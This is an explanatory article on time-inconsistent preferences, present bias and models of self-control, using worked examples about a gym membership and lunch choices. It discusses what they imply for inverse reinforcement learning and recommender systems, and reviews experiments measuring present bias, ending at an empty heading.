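# Time-inconsistent preferences and present bias as a problem for systems that learn what people want

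## What are time-inconsistent preferences, and why do they trouble a system that learns from choices?

A person has time-inconsistent preferences when their ranking of two options reverses merely because time has passed. On Sunday, someone would rather run on Friday morning than sleep in. When Friday morning comes, they would rather sleep in, though they have learned nothing new about running or sleep. The most common form is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Economists have modelled such reversals since the 1950s, and psychologists observed them in animal experiments in the 1960s and 1970s. The subject now also matters in computer science because recommender systems and AI assistants use people's behaviour to estimate what they want. If someone's preferences reverse, the choices a system records will depend on when it records them.

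The standard example is a gym membership, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates with invented numbers. Buying the membership lowers the person's well-being by 1. They can then go home, which has no effect on their well-being, or exercise, which lowers it by 16 through effort and raises it by 30 one step later. The person weights a reward t steps ahead by 1/(1+t), so a reward counts in full now, half as much one step ahead, and a third as much two steps ahead.

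At the start, the plan to buy and then exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Not buying is worth 0, so the person buys. After that, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is worth 0, so the person now prefers to go home, despite having bought the membership in order to exercise.

Only the weights of the effort and the benefit have changed. Exercise is worth doing only if the benefit's weight is more than 16/30, or about 0.53, of the effort's weight. At the start, the benefit has a weight of 1/3 and the effort 1/2, a ratio of 0.67, so exercise is worth doing. At the gym door, the weights are 1/2 and 1, a ratio of 0.5, so it no longer is.

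### Three discount functions

A discount function gives the weight a person puts on a reward according to how long they must wait for it. Three forms recur in the literature, with t for the delay:

- Exponential discounting uses the weight δ^t, with delta between 0 and 1. Each further period of waiting shrinks the weight by the same factor. Work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward, uses the same formula and writes gamma for delta.
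- Hyperbolic discounting uses 1/(1+kt). The weight falls steeply at first and slowly later, and k sets the steepness. The gym example has k = 1.
- Quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting gives an immediate reward the weight 1 and every later reward the weight βδ^t, with beta below 1. Beta is a single penalty on everything that is not happening now.

The differences show best when all three agree on the first step and then part.

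| Delay | Exponential (δ = 0.5) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.5, δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

An exponential discounter who values tomorrow half as much as today gives almost no weight to the week after next. Much milder discounting leads to a similar problem. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) calculate that an exponential discounter who cares just 1 percent more about today than tomorrow must give a day one year away a weight of 0.99^365, or 0.026. They argue that nobody cares 40 times more about now than about next year. Any noticeable impatience over a day or a week is therefore evidence against exponential discounting, whereas the present-bias parameter beta can account for it without changing the long-run discount rate.

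Psychologists proposed the hyperbolic form. Economists adopted the beta-delta form largely because it was easier to work with. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that many economists now think it also fits the psychology better, because the bias seems to be mostly about now versus later, but concede that there is little direct evidence comparing the two forms.

A simple choice about money shows the reversal. A person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 who is offered 100 today or 110 tomorrow takes the 100, because the 110 is worth only 77 to them now. If both payments are 30 days later, they are worth 70 and 77, so the person prefers to wait for the 110. When the thirtieth day arrives, the values are 100 and 77 again, and the person switches back to the 100. A hyperbolic discounter whose k exceeds 0.1 per day reverses in the same way. An exponential discounter cannot, because a 30-day delay multiplies the value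 of both payments by δ^30 and leaves their order unchanged.

The money example holds only for people who spend the money as it arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that discount functions apply to well-being at the moment a person feels it, not to payments. Somebody who can borrow and save freely should take whichever sum is worth more at the going interest rate and then spend it whenever they like. Unpleasant work avoids this problem, and O'Donoghue and Rabin had already used it as an example in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). They expect that virtually everyone asked on February 1 to choose between seven hours of a disagreeable task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15 would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would put the work off. They base this on common experience, not an experiment. With δ = 1, a β below 7/8 is enough to produce the switch.

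### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans stable

Strotz (1956) gave the general result in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, is free to reconsider at every moment, and has correct expectations about the future. Such a person will keep to the original plan only if their discount function is exponential.

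Suppose that in 1956 someone decides how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. These years are one and two years away, so their weights are d(1) and d(2). In 1957 the weights become d(0) and d(1). The person will keep to the earlier division only if the relative weight of the two years has not changed, which requires d(2)/d(1) = d(1)/d(0). The same must hold for every later pair of years, so each extra year of delay must shrink the weight by the same factor, δ, and the only function that does this is δ^t. The relative weight of two dates can therefore depend only on the gap between them, not on how far away they are.

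Under any other function, the ratio changes as time passes for at least some pair of dates, so it is possible to construct a choice between rewards on those dates that the change will reverse. The gym example is such a choice, since its break-even ratio of 0.53 lies between 0.67 and 0.5. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives a formal proof that works the same way, using an agent that must choose between a reward at one date and a different reward at another.

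Strotz's result covers weights that depend only on delay, with the same function applied anew at each moment. Weights can also depend on the calendar date. Strotz's example was champagne on September 26. If he values it more because that day is his birthday, the extra value does not change as the day approaches, so it causes no inconsistency. Lattimore and Hutter extend the analysis to agents whose discount function changes with age, and they find that preferences stay consistent exactly when the weights at each later time are a rescaled copy of the original ones. For example, an agent that cares equally about everything up to a fixed date and not at all about anything afterwards has consistent preferences, though its discounting is not exponential.

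A change of mind is not always a time inconsistency, since people learn things and their tastes and convictions shift. A time-inconsistent reversal is different because anyone who knew the person's discount function could have predicted it from the start. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral judgments change over time, raises the related question of which judgments an AI system should follow when earlier and later ones differ.

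### Naive, sophisticated and resolute

Once preferences reverse, what a person does depends on whether they foresee the reversal and whether they can resist it, as well as on their discount function. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types of agent, and the gym example shows clearly how they differ.

A naive agent does not foresee that its preferences will change. At every step it works out the best plan by its current preferences and takes the first action, wrongly assuming it will carry out the rest. It buys the membership, goes home without exercising, and ends up with −1.

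A sophisticated agent foresees that if it buys, it will change its mind at the gym door and go home, ending up with −1. It therefore does not buy, and gets 0.

A resolute agent carries out its first plan regardless of what it prefers later. It buys and exercises, and gets a payoff of 1, valued from the start.

With exponential discounting, all three would behave identically. A naive agent can do very badly, as in an example from Lattimore and Hutter. Their agent fully counts rewards at the current step and the next one, and ignores everything later. It can stop now and collect 1/2, wait one step for 2/3, or wait longer for 3/4, 4/5 and so on. At each step, waiting once more looks better than stopping, so the agent waits for ever and collects nothing.

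The sophisticated agent's caution has a drawback too, since the agent gives up a plan it would have liked to carry out. It could do better with a commitment device, which is a way for a person to restrict or penalise their own later choices. Suppose the gym offered a contract with a fine worth 2 for any member who skips the session. At the door, exercising would still be worth −1, but going home would be worth −2, so the agent would exercise. At the start, the contract is worth 1, so a sophisticated agent would sign it. A naive agent would see no need for the fine, because it expects to exercise anyway.

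Discount functions are one of several ways to describe a conflict between plan and impulse. In other models, a person has two decision processes. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), for example, platform users decide deliberately whether to engage with an item but impulsively how long to spend on it.

### What a preference learner makes of the empty gym

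A preference learner is any system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that makes this inference explicit. It estimates a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is before discounting. This requires a behavioural model, which is a rule for how a person with given rewards would act. The algorithm searches for rewards that would have produced the observed behaviour under that model.

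Inverse reinforcement learning works at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the method and its older counterpart in econometrics, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe how Google Maps estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The method assumes that people maximise an expected sum of rewards, and the standard version discounts future rewards exponentially, by a constant factor per period. Exponential discounting is probably a harmless assumption for route choice, since a driver at a junction seldom has an earlier plan to abandon, but it is a problem for choices like going to the gym, where people often plan to go and then don't.

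The naive agent buys a membership and then goes home. A learner that assumes exponential discounting with δ = 0.9 cannot fit both choices, even if it already has the costs right and only has to infer what the benefit of exercise is worth to this person. Buying makes sense only if the benefit exceeds 19.0, because 0.81 times the benefit has to cover the price of 1 and a discounted effort of 14.4. Going home makes sense only if the benefit is below 17.8, because otherwise the discounted benefit would outweigh the effort of 16. No benefit satisfies both conditions. Changing δ doesn't help, because the first threshold is 16/δ + 1/δ² and the second is 16/δ, so the first is always higher.

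In practice, inverse reinforcement learning allows for mistakes. Under the most common behavioural model, Boltzmann rationality, better actions are more likely, and the odds between two actions grow exponentially with the difference in their value. With the noise set at a scale of 1, the model gives odds of about 60,000 to 1 that a person for whom the benefit was really worth 30 would exercise. Buying a useless membership costs only 1, and the model gives a mistake of that size a probability of about 27 percent. The learner's best explanation is therefore that the purchase was a mistake and the person cares little for fitness, even though the benefit is really worth 30 to them.

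The first part of the problem is inference, since staying at home does not show that a person does not value fitness. The naive, sophisticated and resolute agents share one reward function and one discount function, but they leave three different records. The sophisticated agent also leaves the same record as someone who gets nothing out of exercise, since neither ever buys. What a learner can infer from a record therefore depends on its model of behaviour, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) likewise treats a correct model of the human as instrumental to finding the right reward function. More data of the same kind may not help. Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who do not discount exponentially, some of the ambiguity remains even with unlimited observation.

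Misreading the reason for a choice matters more for some purposes than others. A gym forecasting attendance needs to know only that a member will not turn up, so a wrong explanation does no harm. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where a false reward function may work perfectly well, from preference elicitation, where the aim is to learn the reward function itself. If an assistant concluded that its user did not care about fitness and stopped suggesting exercise, it would be treating a reward function fit only for imitation as an account of what the user wants.

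The system must also choose what to do, and that problem would remain even if its inference were perfect. Suppose an assistant knows the 16, the 30, the weights 1/(1+t) and that its user is naive. The user has booked a class and now wants to cancel it. Attending beats skipping by 1 to −1 in the user's ranking at the time of booking, but skipping beats attending by 0 to −1 in the ranking at the gym door. Both rankings follow correctly from the same reward function, so more accurate knowledge of the rewards cannot decide between them. Skalse and Abate note that under such preferences there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one course of action is better than another.

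Designers of recommender systems face the same question when they decide whether to optimise for what users choose or for what makes them better off, a dispute that *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) traces to welfare economics. The question also arises when people instruct AI agents. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares agents given a person's past choices with agents given written instructions, in decisions about risk. Choices and instructions can diverge there because people struggle to put their preferences into words. Time inconsistency is another reason they can diverge. Instructions written in advance tend to record what the person planned, while past choices record what they did when the moment came, so whoever decides which to use favours one of the person's two wishes, perhaps without noticing.

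Strotz described this difficulty long before software learned from people's choices. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and he doubted that anyone could answer the ethical question of whose wishes should prevail.

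## What models explain the conflict between plan and impulse?

Strotz's infinity of individuals is one model of a person who plans one thing and does another. Economists and psychologists have since built others. In some, the self that plans and the self that gives in have different preferences, while in others a single person has stable preferences but finds it unpleasant to resist temptation. The models often predict the same behaviour but imply different things about how well off the person is, so it helps to apply them to the same example.

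Someone decides in the morning where to have lunch. One café serves only salad, and another serves salad and cake. The salad is worth 2 at lunch and has no later effect. The cake is worth 6 at lunch and −6 afterwards because it harms the person's health. With no long-run discounting (δ = 1), the salad is worth 2 in total and the cake is worth 0.

### A game between successive selves

Economists first used beta-delta weights to describe generations. *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) models generations that each decide how much to save, favour their own consumption over that of all later generations, and cannot bind their descendants. Kenneth Arrow later revived the idea, assuming that generations accept a duty to treat all generations equally but do not feel compelled to sacrifice themselves completely to it.

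Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied the same weights to one consumer, whom he treats as a sequence of temporal selves. With u for well-being in a period, the self in charge at time t maximises

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …).

Each self controls only its own period. The usual solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every self does the best it can by its own preferences, given what later selves would do in any situation it might leave them. If there is a last period, working backwards from it gives the solution.

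O'Donoghue and Rabin show the method with a person who must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and β is 0.5. Someone without present bias would write the report on the first Saturday and miss the worst film. A sophisticated person reasons backwards:

- On the third Saturday they would put the report off, because missing the 8 now feels worse than missing the 13 a week later, which counts as 6.5.
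- On the second Saturday they would therefore write it, because missing the 5 is better than ending up missing the 13.
- On the first Saturday they can safely wait, because missing the 5 next week counts as only 2.5, less than the 3 on offer now.

"Doing It Now or Later" (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) models this conflict with a student who must skip one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, so the student would do best to write the report on the first Saturday. But the student is present-biased, and gives a sacrifice today twice the weight of the same sacrifice in any later week. A sophisticated student foresees this bias and realizes that waiting past the second Saturday would lead to missing the best film, so they write the report on the second Saturday, one week late. A naive student doesn't foresee the bias, plans each week to write the report the following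 week, and ends up missing the best film.

Foresight can also make a person worse off. Suppose the person instead has one free ticket to use on one of the four Saturdays. On the third Saturday they would see the film worth 8, because the film worth 13 the next week would count as 6.5. Knowing this, they would see the film worth 5 on the second Saturday, because the 8 would count as 4. They therefore see the film worth 3 on the first Saturday, because the 5 counts as 2.5. The sophisticated person sees the worst film, while the naive one waits until the third Saturday and sees the film worth 8.

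In the lunch example, all the payoffs are in the future when the person chooses a café in the morning, so β multiplies all of them and does not affect their ranking. At lunch the salad is worth 2 and the cake 6 − 6β, so the person eats the cake if β is below 2/3. With β = 0.5 the cake is worth 3 and they eat it. If they foresee this, the café with cake is worth 0 to them in the morning, and they go to the salad-only café. A naive person expects to eat salad in either café and sees no reason to avoid the one with cake. With β = 0.8 the cake is worth only 1.2 at lunch, so the person eats the salad. Both cafés are then worth 2, because in this model a cake the person won't eat makes no difference to them.

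Removing an option is worthwhile only when a later self would take it. Consumers in Laibson's model limit their future spending by holding an asset that takes one period to turn into cash, so the next self cannot spend the money. He compares such assets to the goose that laid golden eggs, and reports that more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets held by US households at the end of 1994 were illiquid. People also buy houses to live in, as he acknowledges, so the total does not measure how much commitment they want.

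### A planner and a doer

In the game between selves, the morning self no longer exists by lunchtime. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1977), a working paper published as a journal article in 1981, instead gives the person two sets of preferences at the same time. When it awarded Thaler the economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) summarised the model as a myopic doer, who evaluates options only by their current utility, and a farsighted planner, who cares about utility over the whole lifetime. The doer compares 6 for the cake with 2 for the alternative and always wants the cake, however bad its later effects. The planner counts those effects, compares 0 with 2, and prefers the alternative.

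Thaler and Shefrin treat the person as an organisation and borrow from agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how an owner gets a manager with different interests to do what the owner wants. An owner can change the manager's incentives or restrict the manager's choices, and the planner can do the same to the doer. Guilt that reduced the pleasure of the cake by more than 4 would make the doer choose the salad. A rule against dessert, or going to a café without cake, would remove cake from the doer's options.

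The economist Thomas Schelling described people as sometimes divided between a self that hopes for healthy lungs and a long life and a self that "adores tobacco". The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012) quotes the passage in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*. Platform users who decide deliberately whether to engage but impulsively for how long are a recent example of this division.

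Thaler and Shefrin revised their model in 1988. According to *Unfinished business*, the 1981 version had left open the roles of temptation and of mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on which mental "account" it is in. Shefrin (2025) argues that the evidence favours this behavioural approach over the game-theoretic one, though he helped to invent the model he is judging. Ainslie objects that models of this kind either give willpower a motive of its own, separate from the rewards at stake, or set different parts of the brain against each other. Neither explains why the planner sometimes wins when the temptation is immediately available.

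### Self-control as a cost

*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) divides a person into a long-run self and a series of short-run selves that care only about the present. The long-run self can override the short-run selves, but doing so lowers the person's utility. In the simplest version, the loss is a fixed fraction λ of the immediate pleasure given up. Suppose a salad is worth 2 overall and a cake is worth 0, but the cake gives 4 more units of immediate pleasure. If λ is 0.25, resisting the cake lowers utility by 1, so the salad is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and the person still chooses it. If λ is above 0.5, the loss is greater than 2 and the person eats the cake.

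A proportional cost cannot explain why people find temptation harder to resist when their minds are busy. Suppose the diner is also memorising a number, which takes as much self-control as refusing the cake. With a proportional cost, the task takes 1 off the value of both lunches, and the diner still eats the salad. Suppose instead that the cost is the square of the total self-control used, divided by 16. Refusing the cake alone still costs 4²/16 = 1, but refusing it while memorising the number costs 8²/16 = 4. The salad is now worth 2 − 4 = −2. The cake is worth −1, because only the memory task takes self-control, so the diner eats the cake.

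Rising costs created a problem in Fudenberg and Levine's earlier work, which they corrected in *Timing and Self-Control* (2012). The cost in each period did not depend on how much self-control the person had just used. In the example, two refusals at the same moment would cost 4, but two refusals a moment apart would cost 1 each. They call this implausible, and their revised model has short-run selves who live for more than one period.

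### Temptation without a change of preference

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, started from menus. Their person chooses a set of options now and picks one of them later, as the diner does with cafés and food. They use two utility functions. The commitment utility u ranks options by how good they are when nothing else is available, and the temptation utility v measures how strongly each option tempts. The value of a menu A is

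U(A) = max(u + v) − max(v),

where each maximum runs over the options on the menu. At lunch the person picks whatever maximises u + v, a compromise between judgment and craving. The value of the menu is then the u of the chosen option, minus the gap in v between the most tempting option and the chosen one. That gap is the cost of self-control. If the person gives in to the most tempting option, the gap is zero.

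The formula fits the lunch example if u is total value (salad 2, cake 0) and v is λ times the immediate pleasure (salad 2λ, cake 6λ). With λ = 1, u + v is 4 for the salad and 6 for the cake, so the diner eats the cake and the menu is worth 6 − 6 = 0. With λ = 0.25, u + v is 2.5 for the salad and 1.5 for the cake, so the diner eats the salad, but the menu is worth only 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. A menu with only the salad is worth 2 in both cases.

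Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) show in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* that the beta-delta model and a temptation model of this form predict the same consumption when β = 1/(1+λ). The diner with λ = 1 therefore eats the same lunch as one with β = 0.5, and λ = 0.25 matches β = 0.8. The table assumes that the beta-delta diner is sophisticated.

| Diner | Eats at the café with cake | Value of salad-only café | Value of café with cake: successive selves | Value of café with cake: temptation |
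|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 or λ = 1 | Cake | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 0.8 or λ = 0.25 | Salad | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both models predict that a diner who is going to eat the cake will want it off the menu. If the diner would resist the cake, the game between selves predicts that they would give up nothing to have it removed, but the temptation model predicts that they would give up as much as 1, half the value of the lunch, to avoid having to refuse it.

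The temptation model also explains the conflict without assuming a change of mind. A person can prefer a menu without cake in the morning and still eat cake at lunch if it is there, because the first choice is between menus and the second is between dishes. Gul and Pesendorfer give the example of someone who commits never to smoke, is unexpectedly offered cigarettes, and begins to smoke. That person may still prefer to be somewhere without cigarettes.

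People's rankings of menus could in principle settle whether resisting temptation is costly. Someone who ranks salad alone above salad and cake, and salad and cake above cake alone, expects to resist the cake at a cost. In the game between selves, the mixed menu is always exactly as good as one of the other two. In 2002, Gul and Pesendorfer knew of no experimental evidence about self-control and turned to indirect evidence from savings. If successive selves explain why people lock money away, then locking up a little more is useless to anyone who still has spare cash, because they could already spend more than they do. In a simple model economy, each household would therefore hold only liquid assets or only illiquid ones. If temptation instead depends on how much people *could* spend, every sum locked away helps a little, and households would hold both. Real households hold both houses and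 bank accounts, but they may want the cash for emergencies, so this is only weak evidence for the temptation model.

The formula assumes Set Betweenness, which means that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that this is too restrictive. It can fail when cravings are random. Suppose the diner craves cake on half of all days and crisps on the other half, and that resisting either costs 1. Salad with cake is worth 1.5 on average, and so is salad with crisps. A menu with all three tempts the diner every day and is worth 1, less than either of the smaller menus. Gul and Pesendorfer had recognised such cases in 2001 and ruled them out to stay close to the standard model of choice.

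### One choice as a precedent

Ainslie proposes that people resist a temptation in front of them by treating today's choice as a test case for later ones. His explanation doesn't need a separate penalty for using willpower. The diner with β = 0.5 shows why this could work. If only today's lunch counts, the cake is worth 3 and the salad 2. If the next two lunches also count, with each future salad worth 1 and each future cake 0, then salad on all three days is worth 4 today and cake on all three days is worth 3.

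The best plan is cake today and salad afterwards, worth 5. But every later self will reason the same way about its own lunch, so the diner never starts on the salad. Ainslie describes this as a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Later selves cannot punish an earlier one for eating cake. The diner holds back because a lapse would make future restraint less believable, and today's salad protects nothing if the diner expects to eat cake tomorrow anyway. A diner who treats today's choice as a forecast of later ones compares salad every day, worth 4, with cake every day, worth 3, and eats the salad.

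Ainslie argues that the series is motivating because people discount hyperbolically. He takes four rewards of 10, spaced 10 time units apart, and sets each discount function so that the first reward, 10 units away, is worth 1 now. The four together are worth 1.11 under exponential discounting and 2.15 under hyperbolic discounting, because hyperbolic weights fall more slowly at long delays. He concludes that beta-delta discounting cannot explain willpower, but the calculation depends on a steep δ of 0.794 per unit. With δ = 1, as in the lunch example, the series is motivating enough. Ainslie concedes that a beta-delta discounter who already cares about the distant future could reason from precedent, but replies that such patience is learned and needs its own explanation.

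Experiments support part of the account. Ainslie cites the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, who offered students a choice between a smaller amount of money sooner and a larger amount later, five times. Many more students chose the larger amounts when they had to make all five choices at once than when they expected to choose each time. The pattern was the same with slices of pizza, and Ainslie and a colleague found a similar effect in rats choosing sugar water three trials at a time. These results show that people and rats are more patient about a series of choices than about a single one. But the experimenters linked the choices, so the results don't show that people do this for themselves by treating one choice as a forecast of later ones.

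A precedent also needs a clear boundary. Ainslie notes that about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, but only 5 percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off for long. He attributes the gap to the bright line between some drinking and none. Dieters have no such line because they have to eat something. Drinking and overeating differ in many other ways, so the figures illustrate the idea but don't prove it.

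If a person's expectations about their later choices affect the present one, incentives alone no longer determine what they will do. The same diner could settle into salad or cake, depending on what they expect of themselves. The game between selves has the same property when there is no last period. Gul and Pesendorfer count this against the game, since a person should be able to talk themselves out of a bad pattern in a way that rival players cannot. Ainslie accepts the loss of unique predictions for the sake of a realistic account of willpower.

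### What a record of choices leaves open

Suppose a food-delivery app lists desserts beside the salads, and a user always orders the salad. The desserts do no harm if the user is a series of selves with β = 0.8, but they halve the value of every lunch if the user has temptation preferences that lead to the same choice from every list. A preference learner could not distinguish these two kinds of user by their orders, however many it recorded. It would need to see choices between lists, such as whether the user turns on a setting that hides desserts.

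If Ainslie is right, a single order is also a poor guide to what the user thinks of that one meal. Someone who refuses a slice of cake may like cake very much but be trying to keep to a month of salads. An app that suggested an exception "just for today" would undermine their belief that refusing now helps them keep to the plan, which is what makes refusing worthwhile.

The models also leave the learner with different problems once the user gives in. With successive selves, the morning self wants the desserts hidden and the lunchtime self wants them shown, so the system has to side with one of them. With temptation preferences, there is one person with one ranking of menus, and hiding the desserts makes that person better off. Gul and Pesendorfer see this as an advantage of the temptation model because they object to overruling people's choices on behalf of one of their selves. The answer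 still depends on when the system asks, though. The same person may accept a restriction that starts later and refuse one that starts at once, because at lunchtime even the choice between a list with cake and one without it is subject to temptation.

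## How good is the evidence that people are present-biased?

How badly present bias misleads a preference learner depends on the size of β. With β = 0.5 and no long-run discounting, people abandon a plan whenever the temptation is worth more than half as much as what they planned. With β = 0.95, they abandon it only when the two options are nearly equal in value, so a learner that ignored the reversal would lose little. Most experimental estimates of β are higher than the 0.5 to 0.8 used in the examples so far, and they depend heavily on whether the reward is money.

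### What a one-day experiment cannot test

In the simplest test, a researcher offers someone a choice between $100 now and $105 in a week, and then between $100 in four weeks and $105 in five. Someone who takes the $100 from the first pair and the $105 from the second looks present-biased. But they made both choices at the same time, so the test doesn't show that they would change their mind. In four weeks, they may still want to wait for the $105.

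Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that this test runs together:

- Stationarity: on any given day, a person's ranking of two payments depends on their sizes and the gap between their dates, however far away both dates are.
- Time invariance: the calendar date makes no difference. A person offered $100 now or $105 in a week gives the same answer in March as in February.
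- Time consistency: a person ranks the same two dated payments the same way whenever they are asked, so they keep to their plan.

To measure all three, Halevy ran an experiment with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students already met every week for tutorials, so nobody had to make a special trip to collect a later payment. For each student he found three amounts, each the smallest payment that would persuade the student to wait one more week instead of taking $100.

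| Amount | When the student chose | $100 available in | Larger payment available in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Week 0 | Week 0 | Week 1 |
| B | Week 0 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
| C | Week 4 | Week 4 | Week 5 |

Stationarity means that A = B, time invariance that A = C, and time consistency that B = C. Any two of these equations imply the third. A one-day experiment measures only A and B. If A is larger than B, the student is less patient about the present than about the future. Researchers who conclude from this that the student will change their plan are assuming time invariance.

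Strotz's result rests on the same assumption. In his example of birthday champagne, the value of the champagne depends on the calendar, which violates stationarity, but the plan for drinking it never changes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement on preferences, but stationarity has none.

The 117 students in Halevy's main experiment divided as follows.

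| | Kept to their plan (B = C) | Changed their plan (B ≠ C) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the one-day test (A = B) | 41 | 25 |
| Failed the one-day test (A ≠ B) | 15 | 36 |

The one-day test would have misclassified 40 of them. Among the 61 who changed their plan, 37 became less patient when the date arrived and 24 became more patient. Halevy found that this split did not differ significantly from 50–50. Only 3 of the 117 students fitted the beta-delta model exactly, with A equal to C and both larger than B. A second experiment, with 59 students who did not know they would choose again, gave similar results.

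Requiring exact equality is strict, because a student who wavers by a dollar counts as inconsistent. If differences of $1 count as ties, the share of students who kept to their plan rises from 48 to 60 percent. Random wavering would also move answers in both directions, which is roughly the pattern Halevy saw. Shortage of cash may explain some of the remaining changes. Twenty-five students took every immediate payment on at least one of the lists that offered $100 on the spot, and they included 18 of the 37 who became less patient. Someone who unexpectedly runs out of money by week 4 has a good reason to change their plan, even without present bias.

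### Why money is a poor probe

Halevy's experiment used payments, like most in this literature. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020) distinguish such "money earlier or later" experiments from those that use consumption or effort at set dates. They explain that choices about money partly reflect things other than time preference, such as the interest rate at which people can borrow and save, which is the problem O'Donoghue and Rabin raised.

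Distrust can also produce choices that look just like present bias. In 1981 Thaler wondered whether anyone would believe an experimenter who promised to pay in five years. A person who doubts that the later payment will come has reason to take the money now. So does someone who wants to avoid the bother of coming back for the money or cashing a cheque, and their choice looks the same.

James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger designed an experiment in 2012 to reduce these problems. They split each person's participation fee between the two payment dates, so that everyone collected something on both, and handed out a researcher's business card in case a payment failed to arrive. They also let people divide a sum between the dates instead of choosing one or the other, a method they called the convex time budget. For example, someone with $20 to receive later might give up $1.25 of it for every dollar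 taken now. That person could have $16 now, $20 later, or a mixture such as $8 now and $10 later. By varying the price and the dates, a researcher can estimate beta, delta and how strongly the person prefers to spread out rewards.

When researchers control trust and inconvenience this closely, present bias for money nearly disappears on average. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) list three research teams that found this, and they found much the same when they paid Berkeley students in cash in the laboratory. Their estimate of beta for money was 0.974 using all the choices. Using only choices with a three-week delay, it was 0.988, which they could not distinguish from 1.

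There are two rival explanations for the missing bias. People who trust the payer may have no present bias for money, because money is not consumption. Or the controls may have left no payment that people saw as immediate. *How Soon is Now*, a study with 494 participants in Kenya, points out that many experimenters delayed the earliest payment slightly so that both payments would be equally inconvenient. People may already see a payment at the end of the day as "later". The Kenyan experiment therefore varied whether people got their same-day money right after the session or at the close of business.

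Borrowing and saving probably explain less of people's choices about money than the theory suggests. The choices in Augenblick and colleagues' money experiment implied annual discount rates of between 40 and 140 percent, far higher than if participants had been comparing the offers with a bank account. They also cite an experiment in which explaining the argument about outside interest rates to participants changed their choices only a little. People may not really be discounting money at all. Ericson, White and colleagues found in *Money Earlier or Later* that a simple rule, which weighs the absolute and percentage differences between the options, predicted choices better than exponential or hyperbolic discounting.

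### Snacks, Greek letters and Tetris

Experiments with things people consume as soon as they get them avoid many of these problems. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had people choose snacks in advance, then unexpectedly let them choose again, and found that their choices were inconsistent. Other researchers found inconsistency in choices about squirts of juice and soda over short delays.

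Augenblick and colleagues studied choices about work. Over seven weeks, their participants copied out blurry, meaningless Greek text and completed rows of Tetris, in tasks that took just under a minute each. In week 1 they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, with that week's work due the same day, they divided them again. Each task they did in week 2 took between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks off week 3, depending on the rate. Everyone who finished got $100 in week 7 however they divided the tasks, so their choices depended only on when they preferred to work. They also had to do at least ten tasks of each kind every week, which made logging on equally inconvenient at both dates.

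The 80 participants in the main analysis planned about 9 percent more work for week 2 than they chose when week 2 came. The same students had shown almost no bias in their choices about cash. The students who put work off were also the ones who later chose to make their early plans more binding, which is some evidence that the reversals were not just noise.

Halevy objects that participants made their first choices in the laboratory and their second ones online, so the setting changed along with the date. He also objects that the experimenters picked one choice at random for the participant to carry out, with a 10 percent chance that it would come from week 1 and a 90 percent chance that it would come from week 2. He argues that this difference could produce inconsistency by itself. He notes that in a replication without it, the gap between plan and choice was statistically significant only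 at high interest rates.

The lottery may also have hidden some of the bias. Participants made ten choices in week 2, so each had only a 9 percent chance of counting, and the work they chose was immediate but far from certain. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. If that result holds up, experiments that carry out one choice at random will tend to underestimate the bias people show in ordinary life, where their choices usually take effect.

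### Pooled estimates

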